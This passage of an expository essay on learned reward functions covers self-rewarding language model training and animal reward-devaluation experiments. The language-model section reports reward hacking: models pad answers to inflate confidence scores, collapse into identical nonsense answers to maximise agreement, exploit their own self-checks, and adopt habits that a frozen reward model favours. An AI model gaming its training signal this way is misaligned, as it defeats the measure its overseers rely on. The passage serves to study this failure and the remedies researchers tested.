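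Gershman argues that an agent that sets its own rewards would not benefit for long from making everything rewarding, because it would soon expect reward everywhere and the score would drop to zero. He also offers a second version, in which a fraction of the true value always counts, so that an agent with nothing left to learn still prefers better goals. With a fraction of 0.2, the familiar room scores 0.18. In this version, making everything rewarding would again have some lasting benefit, since it would keep a fifth of its value. Gershman suggests that people may differ in this fraction, and therefore in how easily they deceive themselves.

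The formula also uses the goal's true value, which the agent doesn't know. In practice, the agent would have to predict where its estimates are too low. If it predicted that an estimate was too high, the score would be negative, so the agent would avoid the goal and miss the evidence that would correct the estimate.

Gershman reports no simulations and says the idea is not yet a practical algorithm. Even here, the designer sets the rule that scores the goals. The agent can replace one goal with another, but nothing it experiences can change that rule.

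## Language models trained on rewards they produce themselves

Gershman's proposal is untested, but since 2024 several groups have trained language models on rewards the models compute themselves, and have recorded when this works and when it fails.

A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its policy is the probability it gives to each possible next token. In most of the experiments below, a training program samples a group of answers to one question and gives each a reward, then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The experiments differ mainly in where the rewards come from.

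### Three sources of reward

A *fixed checker* is a program that compares a model's answer with a known solution, or runs the model's code against unit tests (small trial cases with known results). Its rule never changes, but someone has to supply the solutions, and it can reject correct answers. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested a mathematics checker called Math-Verify. Of the 360 answers it accepted, 345 were correct, but it rejected 204 other correct answers, mainly because it could not read unusual formats.

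A *reward model* is a second neural network that learns to score answers from people's judgements. People compare two answers, A and B, and training adjusts the network's scores to fit their choices:

chance that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If a preference reward model scores response A one point higher than response B, it predicts that people will prefer A about 73 percent of the time. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that these models are still valuable for tasks like counselling and fiction, where no program can check quality. Developers usually freeze the reward model before they train the language model on its scores.

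A *self-generated reward* comes from the language model's own outputs. It can be the model's confidence in each token, the agreement among several of its answers, or a score it outputs when prompted to grade an answer.

| Source of reward | What changes during training | Status of the reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed checker | Nothing | Fixed |
| Frozen reward model | Nothing, though people's judgements shaped it beforehand | Fixed |
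| Confidence or agreement | The model's outputs, which the rule takes as input | Fixed, with a learned input |
| The model as its own judge | The network that applies the scoring criteria | Partly adaptable |
| Reward model updated during training | The rule itself | Adaptable |

Rewards for confidence and agreement resemble the curiosity rule in this respect. But a curiosity reward shrinks as the agent learns, while a reward for agreement grows as the model's answers become more alike, so each reward makes further agreement more likely.

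### A model as its own judge

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) started this line of work with *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They argued that a frozen reward model cannot improve while the language model trains, and may be limited by human judgement. In their method, the same language model writes several answers to an instruction, scores them, and learns to prefer the higher-scoring ones. The process then repeats.

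*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reproduces the scoring instructions, which use a five-point scale. An answer gets one point for being relevant, another for addressing a substantial part of the question, and so on. The instructions therefore fix the standard, but training can change how the model applies it.

After three rounds of training, the model, Llama 2 70B, outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions. It also became better at judging answers. But AlpacaEval uses another language model to compare answers, so some of the gain may come from preferences that the two models share. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that such self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics. Later researchers tried simpler reward signals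 there.

### How a vote can reward a shared mistake

The simplest of these signals is a majority vote. The model answers the same question many times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

Voting among a model's answers often finds the right one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30 percent of the time. If its wrong answers are all different, the right answer still wins the vote. On a set of school mathematics problems, voting among 40 answers raised one model's accuracy from 56.5 to 74.4 percent without further training.

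The vote fails when many of the wrong answers are the same. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 42. In ten attempts, the model answers 56 five times because of a common mistake, 42 three times, and something else twice. Each 56 gets a reward of 1 and every other answer gets 0, so the average reward is 0.5. Since 56 scores above the average and 42 scores below it, training makes the model less likely to give the correct answer.

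He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a formula for how far this can go. If *p* is the winning answer's share, then its share after one full round of training is:

new share = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

The number *k* is larger when training lets the model move further from its previous behaviour. The table below shows how the example develops with *k* = 2. The second column shows what would happen if 42 had the same 30 percent share but no wrong answer had more than 5 percent.

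| Round | Scattered errors: share of 42 | Shared error: share of 42 | Shared error: share of 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| 1 | 46% | 20% | 67% |
| 2 | 63% | 12% | 80% |
| 3 | 77% | 7% | 89% |
| 4 | 87% | 4% | 94% |

The average reward rises in both cases, and the reward can't be used to tell them apart. Actual training takes smaller steps, but He and colleagues prove that if the same answer keeps winning and every update raises its share, the model still ends up giving only the answer that was most common at the start. Training on votes therefore depends on the model already giving the right answer more often than any single wrong one.

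### Confidence as the reward

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a language model for *self-certainty*, which measures how far the model's predictions are from treating every possible next token as equally likely. With only two possible tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0, 0.9 and 0.1 would score 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 would score 1.61. The reward for an answer is its average score per token.

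They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared the new reward with rewards from a fixed checker and from a vote. The table gives the larger model's accuracy on two mathematics tests and two programming tests.

| Reward | GSM8K (maths) | MATH500 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) | CRUXEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
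| Fixed checker | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

The model trained on self-certainty came close to the others in mathematics and did much better at programming, which was not part of its training. The smaller model's score on MATH500 rose from 9 to 53 percent. Before training, though, that model produced repetitive nonsense when given questions in a chat format, so much of the gain probably came from learning to answer coherently.

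Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the scorer should change along with the model. When a frozen copy of the original model scored the answers, the model being trained learned after about 100 updates to inflate its confidence score by adding an already solved problem to each answer. Answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. When the current model scored its own answers, training stayed stable.

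Other versions of the method failed even with an up-to-date scorer:

- The original settings made larger models collapse at the very start of training. The 7-billion-parameter model solved the problem and then went on to an unrelated one. A simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more answers per question fixed this.
- A reward for low entropy, a different measure of confidence, led the 1.5-billion-parameter model to repeat one character whatever the question.
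- A reward for the total probability of an answer made answers very short, because every extra token lowers the total. Averaging over tokens made them too long.
- A Llama model without instruction training stayed at almost zero accuracy.

Self-certainty also worked well as preparation for training with the checker. One pass through the problems with self-certainty and then one with the checker gave 67.2 percent on MATH500, compared with 64.4 percent for two passes with the checker. Averaging the two signals throughout gave no such benefit.

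### Agreement as the reward

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes among 32 answers to each question. They used three sets of problems and tested the model on separate competition problems.

| Training problems | Best result | Later training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (12,000) | About equal to training with known answers | Collapsed after more than two passes |
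| Past AIME competitions (919) | About equal to training with known answers | No collapse in ten passes |
| DAPO (17,398, harder) | 75% of the final result with known answers | Declined after 400–600 steps, then collapsed |

At its best, the model was roughly twice as accurate on all three sets as it was before training. On DAPO, the reward then jumped as accuracy fell. By step 1,200, the model answered every question with incoherent text followed by the number 1. This earns the maximum reward because identical answers always agree. A 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO and stayed stable on MATH, with mixed results on the AIME problems.

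The experiment does not show that the collapsed model wanted agreement. The reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the network, and the model never receives it as an input. Training made the model more likely to output "1", which may be only a habit. The rats in the devaluation test had to press a new lever to hear the tone. Shafayat and colleagues did not run a comparable test, which would give the model an unfamiliar task in which it could produce agreement only by doing something that training had never rewarded. The same caution applies to every experiment in this section, including the successful ones, because a model rewarded for correct answers need not want to be correct.

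### How far self-generated rewards can go

He et al. looked for settings that would prevent collapse. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 DAPO problems with five self-generated rewards, and varied four settings, including the number of answers per question and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five rewards. Even with the most stable combination of settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

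Self-certainty and majority voting declined most slowly. Zhao and colleagues' longer comparison covered two passes through a smaller set, so their stable result does not rule out a later decline.

He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, as the voting formula predicts.

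The number of problems mattered more than most settings. With 32 or 128 problems, training stayed stable for 600 steps, but with 512 or more, it collapsed. Once all the answers to a question agree, each one earns exactly the average reward and the updates stop. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that with a small set, the model may reach this point on every question before it learns to earn the reward by giving them all the same answer.

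The early gains in test scores do not show that the reward picked out correct answers during training. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems on which its most common answer was nearly always wrong. Training reinforced these errors, but accuracy on other problems still rose. They suggest that training makes the model more likely in general to give its most common answer, which helps wherever that answer is right. Not every reward has this effect, since random rewards severely damaged Zhao and colleagues' model.

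### What kept training stable

One remedy Shafayat and colleagues found was to stop training early, using known answers to 1 percent of the problems to detect when performance peaked. Another was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO, which prevented collapse for three passes and gave results comparable to training on the whole set with known answers. They could select the easy problems without knowing any answers by choosing those on which the model gave the same answer most often.

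The third remedy was to take the original model's majority vote on every problem once and keep those answers as fixed labels. Training then stayed stable, and the results were about as good as the best ones from the changing vote. This seems to contradict the finding of Zhao and colleagues, whose model collapsed when they froze the scorer.

The likely explanation is that the two groups froze different things. With fixed labels, the model gains reward only by giving one particular answer to each question. A frozen confidence scorer rates any text, which leaves the model many more errors to exploit. With an updated vote, the model's own answers determine what counts as right, so the process is riggable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense. Fixed labels remove that influence but make the original mistakes permanent.

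Another approach is to reward variety. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) calculated how strong this reward must be to prevent collapse. In their simplest model, with ten possible answers, a strength of 0.1 is enough if the answers start evenly spread. Once one answer has half the total, the required strength is 0.28, so collapse is easiest to prevent at the start.

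They also proved that an incentive that treats all answers alike cannot change which answers are more common than others. In the earlier example, it could keep 42 from disappearing, but 56 would remain the most common answer. Their experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model was consistent with this. A bonus for rare answers prevented collapse. Compared with voting alone, it raised the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was correct but lowered the chance that a single attempt was correct.

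He and colleagues had more success with Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. They had the model check its own solutions and used its verdicts as the reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own checking, but their accuracy then recovered and true performance kept rising. An instruction-trained version of the model improved from just over 60 percent to more than 80 percent. The version without instruction training succeeded with only one of two checking prompts.

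The model produced the verdicts, but their correctness depended on the rules of arithmetic. Self-checking can therefore add information that a vote lacks, provided the model checks answers more reliably than it solves problems.

### Reward models that change with the policy

Researchers have also tried updating a separate reward model during training. Hong and colleagues alternated between training the language model on the reward model's scores and updating the reward model. To update it, they had another model turn answers that Math-Verify had accepted into wrong ones, then trained the reward model to score the originals higher.

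The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Fixed checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Updated reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(Hong and colleagues report the first two Qwen averages as 54.93 and 38.91, which do not match their scores on the individual tests.)

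With the frozen reward model, Qwen's performance collapsed at around step 120, while its reward rose nearly to the maximum. Updating the reward model prevented the collapse, but the result was only half a point better than using the checker alone, and the updates relied on that checker and on known answers. The experiment shows that an adaptable reward can stay accurate when a reliable fixed standard corrects it, but not that the reward model could have stayed accurate without one.

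More accurate reward models do not necessarily solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared language models rewarded by two judges of the same size, only one of which had been trained to judge. When both judges reasoned before giving a verdict, the model rewarded by the trained judge reached a quality rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of the model rewarded by the untrained judge. When the judges gave only a verdict, the model rewarded by the trained judge stayed ahead throughout.

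Baldo and colleagues studied counselling and creative writing, where no checker exists. They kept the reward model frozen but added a changing list of penalties. Every five steps, a separate language model searched 32 recent responses for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and could add one penalty to the list. A third model then checked every response, and each penalty that applied lowered the reward by 0.5. Penalties that no longer applied to any response were removed from the list.

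They trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and measured quality with separate tests.

| Task and reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing, with changing penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, about 60 percent of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The penalties reduced the decline but did not remove it. The model that wrote the penalties also graded the counselling test, which could have favoured the new method, but the difference in final scores was even larger with a different grader (4.06 against 3.54).

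Baldo and colleagues also tried correcting the reward model once and freezing it again. They added about 15,000 comparisons targeting the known bad habits to the original 30,000, then trained a new language model with the corrected reward model. Its reward rose while its quality fell, as before, and most of the habits it developed were new. Continual correction worked better, but it can penalise a habit only after the habit has appeared in the responses.

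## What animal experiments show about innate and acquired rewards

Training a language model shows which behaviour a reward produces, but not whether the model has come to value anything. Researchers can test this more directly in animals by making a reward worthless, or changing what an animal's body needs, and seeing what the animal still works for. Their experiments also reveal biases that animals bring to any training.

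### Biases in what animals learn

Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of Cue to Consequence in Avoidance Learning*, let thirsty rats drink sweet water from a spout. Each lick also set off a flash of light and a click. They then made some of the rats sick with X-rays or a poison, and gave others electric shocks. They later tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The sick rats avoided the taste but not the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the reverse.

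A learner that treated all kinds of cues alike would have associated all three with sickness, because the cues had always occurred together. Experience determined which taste the rats came to dislike, but they were already disposed to associate sickness with taste. This disposition might not have been innate, however, because the rats were adults and might have learned from earlier meals that food causes stomach trouble.

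Selection experiments on fruit flies show that evolution can produce this kind of bias. In *Experimental Evolution of Prepared Learning* (2014), Dunlap and Stephens paired quinine, a bitter chemical, with colours or odours, and controlled which flies' eggs produced the next generation. In some populations, avoiding an odour previously paired with quinine improved a fly's chance of reproducing, but avoiding a colour paired with quinine did not. After 40 generations, these flies learned more readily about odours and less readily about colours.

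Dunlap and Stephens's 2009 experiment tested when learning should evolve at all. Flies first sampled two flavoured surfaces, one of which contained quinine, and then chose where to lay their eggs. The experiment varied the two quantities described earlier, how fixed the best choice was and how reliable experience was. Over 30 generations, selection favoured learning where experience was reliable and the best flavour kept changing, and acted against it where experience was unreliable and the best flavour stayed the same. This matches the prediction of Stephens's model that only some kinds of change make learning useful.

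Both experiments used quinine as the punishment, so they show how evolution adjusts inborn preferences and the ability to learn from a bad taste, but not whether a fly can learn to find something new unpleasant in itself.

Built-in tendencies can also disrupt behaviour that an animal has learned. Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for shows and advertisements, describe several cases in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961). They taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" in return for food. The pigs did this eagerly at first, but after some weeks they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. A raccoon with two coins rubbed them together instead of letting go. These habits grew stronger even though they delayed the food. The Brelands called this "instinctive drift".

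Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, suggest that a cue can take on some of the properties of the reward it predicts, so a pig treats a coin that predicts food somewhat like food. The animal's response also depends on what the cue is. When the arrival of another rat signals food, a hungry rat approaches and grooms the other rat rather than trying to eat it.

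The pigs resemble Dabney and Barto's artificial agent, which circled among high-value squares and never reached its goal. But the pigs' behaviour does not prove that the coins had become rewarding, because the coins may only have triggered the movements that pigs use to find food. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter has to test whether an animal will learn something new to obtain the cue.

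### Food that a rat has not tasted while full

Such a test also has to establish what the animal knows about the original reward. In Balleine's 1992 experiment, described earlier, full rats kept pressing a lever for food until they had eaten some of it while full, perhaps because they did not yet know that they would enjoy it less.

*Motivational control after extended instrumental training* describes a replication that also compared rats that had eaten the food pellets while not hungry, between training and testing, with rats that had not. In the test without food, only the rats with this experience pressed less when full. The size of this effect depended on how much training the rats had received. Rigoli notes more generally that an action becomes resistant to devaluation after long training.

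Experiments with thirst give a similar result. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, an essay that applies Byrnes's theory of the brain to these findings, describes rats that learned while hungry to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the experimenters made them thirsty and disconnected both devices, the rats used the lever no more than the chain. But rats that had previously drunk the sugar water while thirsty strongly preferred the lever.

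Sickness after eating a food also has its full effect only once the animal tastes the food again. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, by Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), rats fell ill after consuming sucrose, but only those that later tasted it again worked less to get it.

Like Balleine's original result, all of these are compatible with a fixed reward rule, because the second tasting may only correct the rat's prediction.

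### Working for a cue after the food has turned bad

In *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation of the unconditioned stimulus*, Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) ran the devaluation test described earlier. According to Rigoli, their rats learned that a cue signalled sugar water, then received the sugar water with lithium chloride, which made them sick. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue.

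Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007), in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, repeated the test with 11 rats. A 30-second cue came before flavoured sucrose pellets. One group then ate the pellets for ten minutes and received a lithium chloride injection straight afterwards. The other group got the same injections but ate the pellets on different days. This continued for two or three sessions, until the first group refused the pellets.

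In the final test, the experimenters removed the food cup and gave each rat two new devices. One produced the food cue for a second about every other time the rat used it, and the other produced a control cue in the same way. Both groups worked more for the food cue than for the control cue, and making the food repulsive had no detectable effect.

These rats were given the pellets again after their first sickness and refused them, so they probably knew that the food had become unpleasant. That largely rules out the explanation that fits Balleine's rats. However, the experiment used so few animals that it could have missed a moderate effect of devaluation. Another 12 rats without brain damage, used as controls in another part of the study, gave the same result.

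Burke and colleagues also found that rats will work for a cue that tells them only *which* food is coming. They used an effect called blocking, in which an animal learns little about a new cue if an older cue already predicts the outcome. Suppose that one light signals banana pellets and another signals grape pellets, which the rat likes equally. The experimenters then added a sound to each light and gave banana pellets after both pairs:

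- The sound with the banana light gave no new information, so the rat had nothing to learn from it.
- The sound with the grape light revealed that the flavour would be banana. It did not signal a better outcome, since the rat already expected something equally good.

Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, neither sound should gain value, because the reward equals the prediction. Yet the five rats in this part of the study worked about as hard for the sound that revealed the flavour as for a fully trained cue. In related work by the same laboratory, rats stopped working for such a sound once the food became repulsive.

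A cue can therefore motivate a rat in two ways. It can remind the rat of a particular food, in which case spoiling that food removes the motivation. It can also have a more general appeal that remains after the food is spoiled.

In one study, rats with damage to the basolateral amygdala, a region deep in the brain, learned normally that a cue came before food but would not work to obtain the cue. In some of the rats, the damage extended into a neighbouring region, so the study does not show exactly which tissue mattered.

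### A stored prediction or a new reward

The general appeal of a cue could still be a *cached value*, a stored prediction that stays the same when the food is spoiled.

Rigoli accepts that the cue gets its value this way, but says the value then becomes part of the reward function. He argues that anyone who accepts that a reward function can be learned must accept something like this, because a cached value attaches to the cue itself rather than to what follows it. His reply shows that an acquired reward could start as a cached value, but not that every cached value an animal acts on has become a reward.

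Dayan and Berridge offer another explanation, which they call "defocusing". With long training, the rat's expectation may blur from "banana pellet" to "something tasty". Learning that banana pellets cause sickness would then have little effect on that expectation. They compare defocusing to smelling food in the street and feeling hungry without knowing what is cooking.

The explanations imply different results in further tests:

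| Why the rat works for the cue | Food made repulsive | Rat has eaten its fill of everything | Cue keeps appearing without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| It expects that particular food | Stops | Stops, if it has eaten while full before | Stops |
| The cue has a cached value | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| It expects something tasty | Continues | Stops, if it has eaten while full before | Stops |
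| The cue is rewarding in itself | Continues | Continues | Continues |

Parkinson and colleagues' result rules out only the first row. Dayan and Berridge recommend varying hunger and thirst to distinguish a vague expectation from a cached value.

The last column is the hardest for Rigoli to explain, because rats stop working for a cue when it keeps appearing without food (extinction). He replies that the cue's value may survive in other settings or return with time, but this has not yet been tested for acquired rewards.

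In Burke and colleagues' test, the rats earned cues without food, yet the control rats' preference for the food cue grew over three days. This does not necessarily mean that the cue's reward value resisted extinction, because the preference score could rise even as the rats responded less for both cues. The score was the difference between the numbers of responses for the two cues, divided by their total. A rat that made 30 responses for the food cue and 20 for the control cue would score 0.2. If these fell to 12 and 4, the score would rise to 0.5. The cue was also much shorter than in training and the food cup was gone, so the rats may not have connected the test with the earlier meals.

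Second-order conditioning provides further evidence. Rigoli describes a 1980 experiment by Rescorla in which a visual cue signalled food. A tone then signalled the visual cue, with no food present. When the experimenter later made the food worthless, the rats stopped responding to the visual cue but still responded to the tone. In similar experiments with electric shocks, rats remained afraid of the tone even after the visual cue had stopped frightening them.

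Rigoli concludes that the tone's value had become fully independent of the food. But the rats only had to react to the tone, not work for it. Dayan and Berridge report the standard alternative explanation, that a second-order cue triggers a response directly, without bringing any outcome to mind. As Rigoli acknowledges, no one has tested whether rats would press a new lever for a second-order cue after devaluation.

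Value can also spread only so far from cue to cue. Suppose the visual cue has a cached value of 0.89 and the learning fraction is 0.2, as in the earlier examples. Each time the tone comes before the visual cue, the tone's value moves towards that of the visual cue, while the visual cue loses value because no food follows. The tone's value peaks at about 0.36 after four or five pairings and falls to 0.05 by the twentieth. If cues have only cached values, a chain of them needs continued primary reward to keep its value.

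A cue can also become rewarding or punishing by signalling that something will not happen. Rigoli cites experiments in which rats preferred options that produced a signal meaning "no shock", and one in which pigeons avoided a stimulus that had signalled the absence of food. He suggests that a cue becomes rewarding when it signals a better outcome than the animal expected, and punishing when it signals a worse one. But experimenters have not yet shown that rats want a safety signal for itself rather than for the safety it predicts.

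### A repulsive cue that became attractive at once

In Parkinson and colleagues' experiment, the rats' behaviour stayed the same after the reward's worth changed. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, report that their rats' behaviour did change. When a metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, they squirted water three times as salty as seawater into the rats' mouths. A different lever signalled a squirt of sugar solution, and a third signalled nothing. The rats nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

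After at least 50 such pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that imitate a severe lack of salt, a condition the rats had never experienced. The next day, the salt lever appeared without salt water. The rats approached it on its first appearance, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day.

The rats' behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so the drugs had not simply made them want to gnaw metal. Most of the rats also made the mouth movements that rats make when something tastes good. Once their salt levels had recovered, the salt lever became partly repulsive again, although they had not tasted the strong salt solution since the day of the test.

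A cached value cannot explain this change, because every pairing with salt had made the lever's stored value more negative. Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Leaving out rewards further in the future, it is:

attraction now = learned value + log κ

The number κ depends on the body's current state and equals 1 in the state in which the animal learned. In an invented example, the lever's learned value is −2. When κ is 1, its logarithm is zero and the attraction stays at −2. If a lack of salt raises κ to 20, the attraction becomes −2 + ln 20 ≈ 1. Multiplying the learned value by κ would not work, because multiplying −2 by 20 would make the lever more repulsive.

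However, if κ applied to everything, the sugar and control levers would have become more attractive too. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the rats must have stored the lever's link to a salty taste separately from how unpleasant that taste had been.

*Reward Bases* describes a simple mechanism that would allow this. As in Millidge's proposal for AI systems, the brain would store a separate value for each kind of reward and weight these values by current need. In the rats, the lever would still predict salt, but the weight for salt would change from negative to positive. The model also explains recordings in which the dopamine response to a cue fell on the first trial after devaluation, before the animal had received any of the devalued reward.

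The change in the weight must be innate, since the rats had never needed salt before. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the change also appears in the activity of dopamine neurons, whose signals help animals learn from reward. When rats with normal salt levels tasted a salty solution, these neurons became less active than usual. After salt depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks in activity than sucrose did. By the definition used so far, this is a fixed reward function whose output depends on the state of the body.

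### Why salt needed no tasting but food did

Balleine's rats had to eat while full before they stopped working for food, but Robinson and Berridge's rats wanted the salt lever without first tasting salt in their new state. Robinson and Berridge attribute this difference to the type of learning. Their lever appeared before the salt regardless of what the rat did, and they propose that the body's state can act directly on such cues. A rat deciding whether to perform an action instead relies on its memory of how good the result was.

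*Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* suggests that timing matters more. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds and the squirt of salt water came as soon as it withdrew, whereas Balleine's rats had to press a lever, walk to the food tray and open a flap. In Byrnes's theory, learned predictors send signals to innate circuits when a particular bodily event, such as a salty taste, is about to happen. The essay proposes that these predictions fade within seconds, while a general sense that a plan is good can last through many steps. The innate circuits would then receive a prediction of the salt but not of food that was several steps away.

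The essay supports this with an overlooked detail of Balleine's experiment. Rats that were hungry in training and full in the test pressed the lever often but did not go on to open the flap. Rats that were full in training and hungry in the test pressed the lever slowly but opened the flap frequently. Opening the flap is as much an action as pressing the lever, so the difference between cues and actions cannot by itself explain why hunger affected only flap opening. The flap may have smelled of food, but a 1995 follow-up also found that prior tasting mattered less for actions closer to the food.

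Dickinson, who worked with Balleine, had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he set out to find more watermelon, and felt nauseous only when he got close to the stalls.

A direct test would be to leave a gap of several seconds between the salt lever and the squirt during training. If the essay is right, salt-deprived rats should then find the lever much less attractive.

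### A song copied from a tutor

In the rat experiments, new rewards depend on food, drink or pain, but young songbirds acquire a standard for their song without any of these. *Correctness is its own reward* (2025) describes how a young male zebra finch first memorises the song of an adult male tutor, then later practises on his own until his song resembles the one he remembers. No one rewards him for a good attempt, so his brain has to compute a reward from how well the sounds match his memory.

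Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues (2014), in *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning*, found a brain area that seems to transmit this evaluation. It receives signals from hearing areas and sends signals to dopamine neurons. Its cells responded quickly when the experimenters played disruptive sounds to a singing bird, but not when the bird was silent. Birds with damage to the area were bad at learning to sing.

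The dopamine neurons in turn connect to Area X, a part of the brain that helps control song. According to *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds* (2025), young zebra finches with depleted dopamine in Area X copied their tutors poorly. Damage to these connections also made adult Bengalese finches worse at correcting errors in pitch. But the pitch of their songs fell over several days regardless of what they heard, so the damage affected more than learning. *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds* (2019) concludes that dopamine may also influence how much effort a bird makes.

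The newest recordings show that the dopamine signal changes with practice. *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* (2026) cites studies in which dopamine activity followed the quality of individual syllables as young finches learned. Its analysis of data from one of these studies found another signal at the start of the motif, the sequence of syllables that a finch repeats. This signal was absent about 70 days after hatching but present at about 89 days, when the song was nearly fixed.

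In rats that learn a task for food, dopamine activity likewise moves from the food to the earliest cue that predicts it. If song works the same way, the new signal reflects a learned prediction that the motif will go well, while the reward still comes from the match with the tutor's song. The paper treats this comparison as an open question, because a singing bird has no separate cue and gets no immediate external reward.

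Two finches with different tutors can hear themselves sing the same syllable, and it will be correct for one and a mistake for the other. Experience has therefore changed what each bird finds rewarding, even if both predict equally well how they will sound. As with the gosling's imprinting, genes make a match rewarding, and the bird learns what to match from its tutor. In Byrnes's thought experiment about a bird learning to sing, the designer had to build in the score for a good song, but in real finches much of that score can come from an example.

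The connections to Area X also fit Byrnes's proposal that the singing muscles have their own reward signal. But this signal may not be independent of other rewards, since adult finches need the same dopamine neurons to learn to change their pitch through outside reinforcement.

### What experience changed

The experiments can be sorted by whether experience changed which object was rewarding, how strong a reward was, or the rule itself.

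| Experiment | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Rats made sick after a new taste | The object: one taste became unpleasant | The tendency to blame tastes for sickness |
| Balleine's full rats | The predicted strength of a reward | The rule that food is worth less when full |
| Parkinson and colleagues' cue | The object, or only a cached value | The reward for food in general |
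| Robinson and Berridge's salt lever | The strength of a reward, from negative to positive, through bodily state | The rule linking salt to need |
| Finches with different tutors | The standard that the rule applies | The rule that matching is rewarding |
| Dunlap and Stephens's flies | Inborn preferences and ease of learning, over generations | The use of quinine as a punishment |

None of these animals replaced the rule by which it acquired its rewards. The finches came closest, because they learned from experience the standard by which they judged every later attempt at singing. But they acquired that standard through an inherited process that gave them a song to copy and not, for example, a new taste for food.

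Rigoli claims that experience can change the strength of innate rewards, "even dramatically", but is unlikely to erase them. His main examples are addictive drugs, whose effects change with repeated use, and chronic pain. The salt experiment is weaker support than it first appears, because the body's need for salt caused the reversal, rather than experience.

Taste aversion is the most obvious challenge to Rigoli's claim. Burke and colleagues' rats had readily eaten sucrose pellets, but after two or three bouts of sickness they refused them despite being hungry. If the innate reward is for that particular food, experience erased it, at least for a time. But the rats may have become averse to only one flavour of pellet and still found other sweet foods rewarding. Rigoli's claim is more plausible if the innate reward is for sweetness in general, but these experiments did not test it.

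The claim also follows partly from Rigoli's definition. He calls a reward innate if virtually every member of a species finds it rewarding, so a reward that experience often erased would not qualify. A fairer test would pair sweetness with sickness across many different foods from an early age, then stop the pairings and wait several months. If the animals came to enjoy a new sweet food without training, the innate reward would have survived. If they kept avoiding sweet foods despite many harmless meals, experience would have done more than adjust the reward's strength.

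## How people turn goals and social approval into rewards

The animals in the previous section acquired new rewards through repeated meals, sickness or practice, but a person can adopt a new goal after hearing one sentence. If people learn from reaching that goal as they would from getting money or food, their reward functions may be far easier to change than those of rats.

### Learning from a picture seen once

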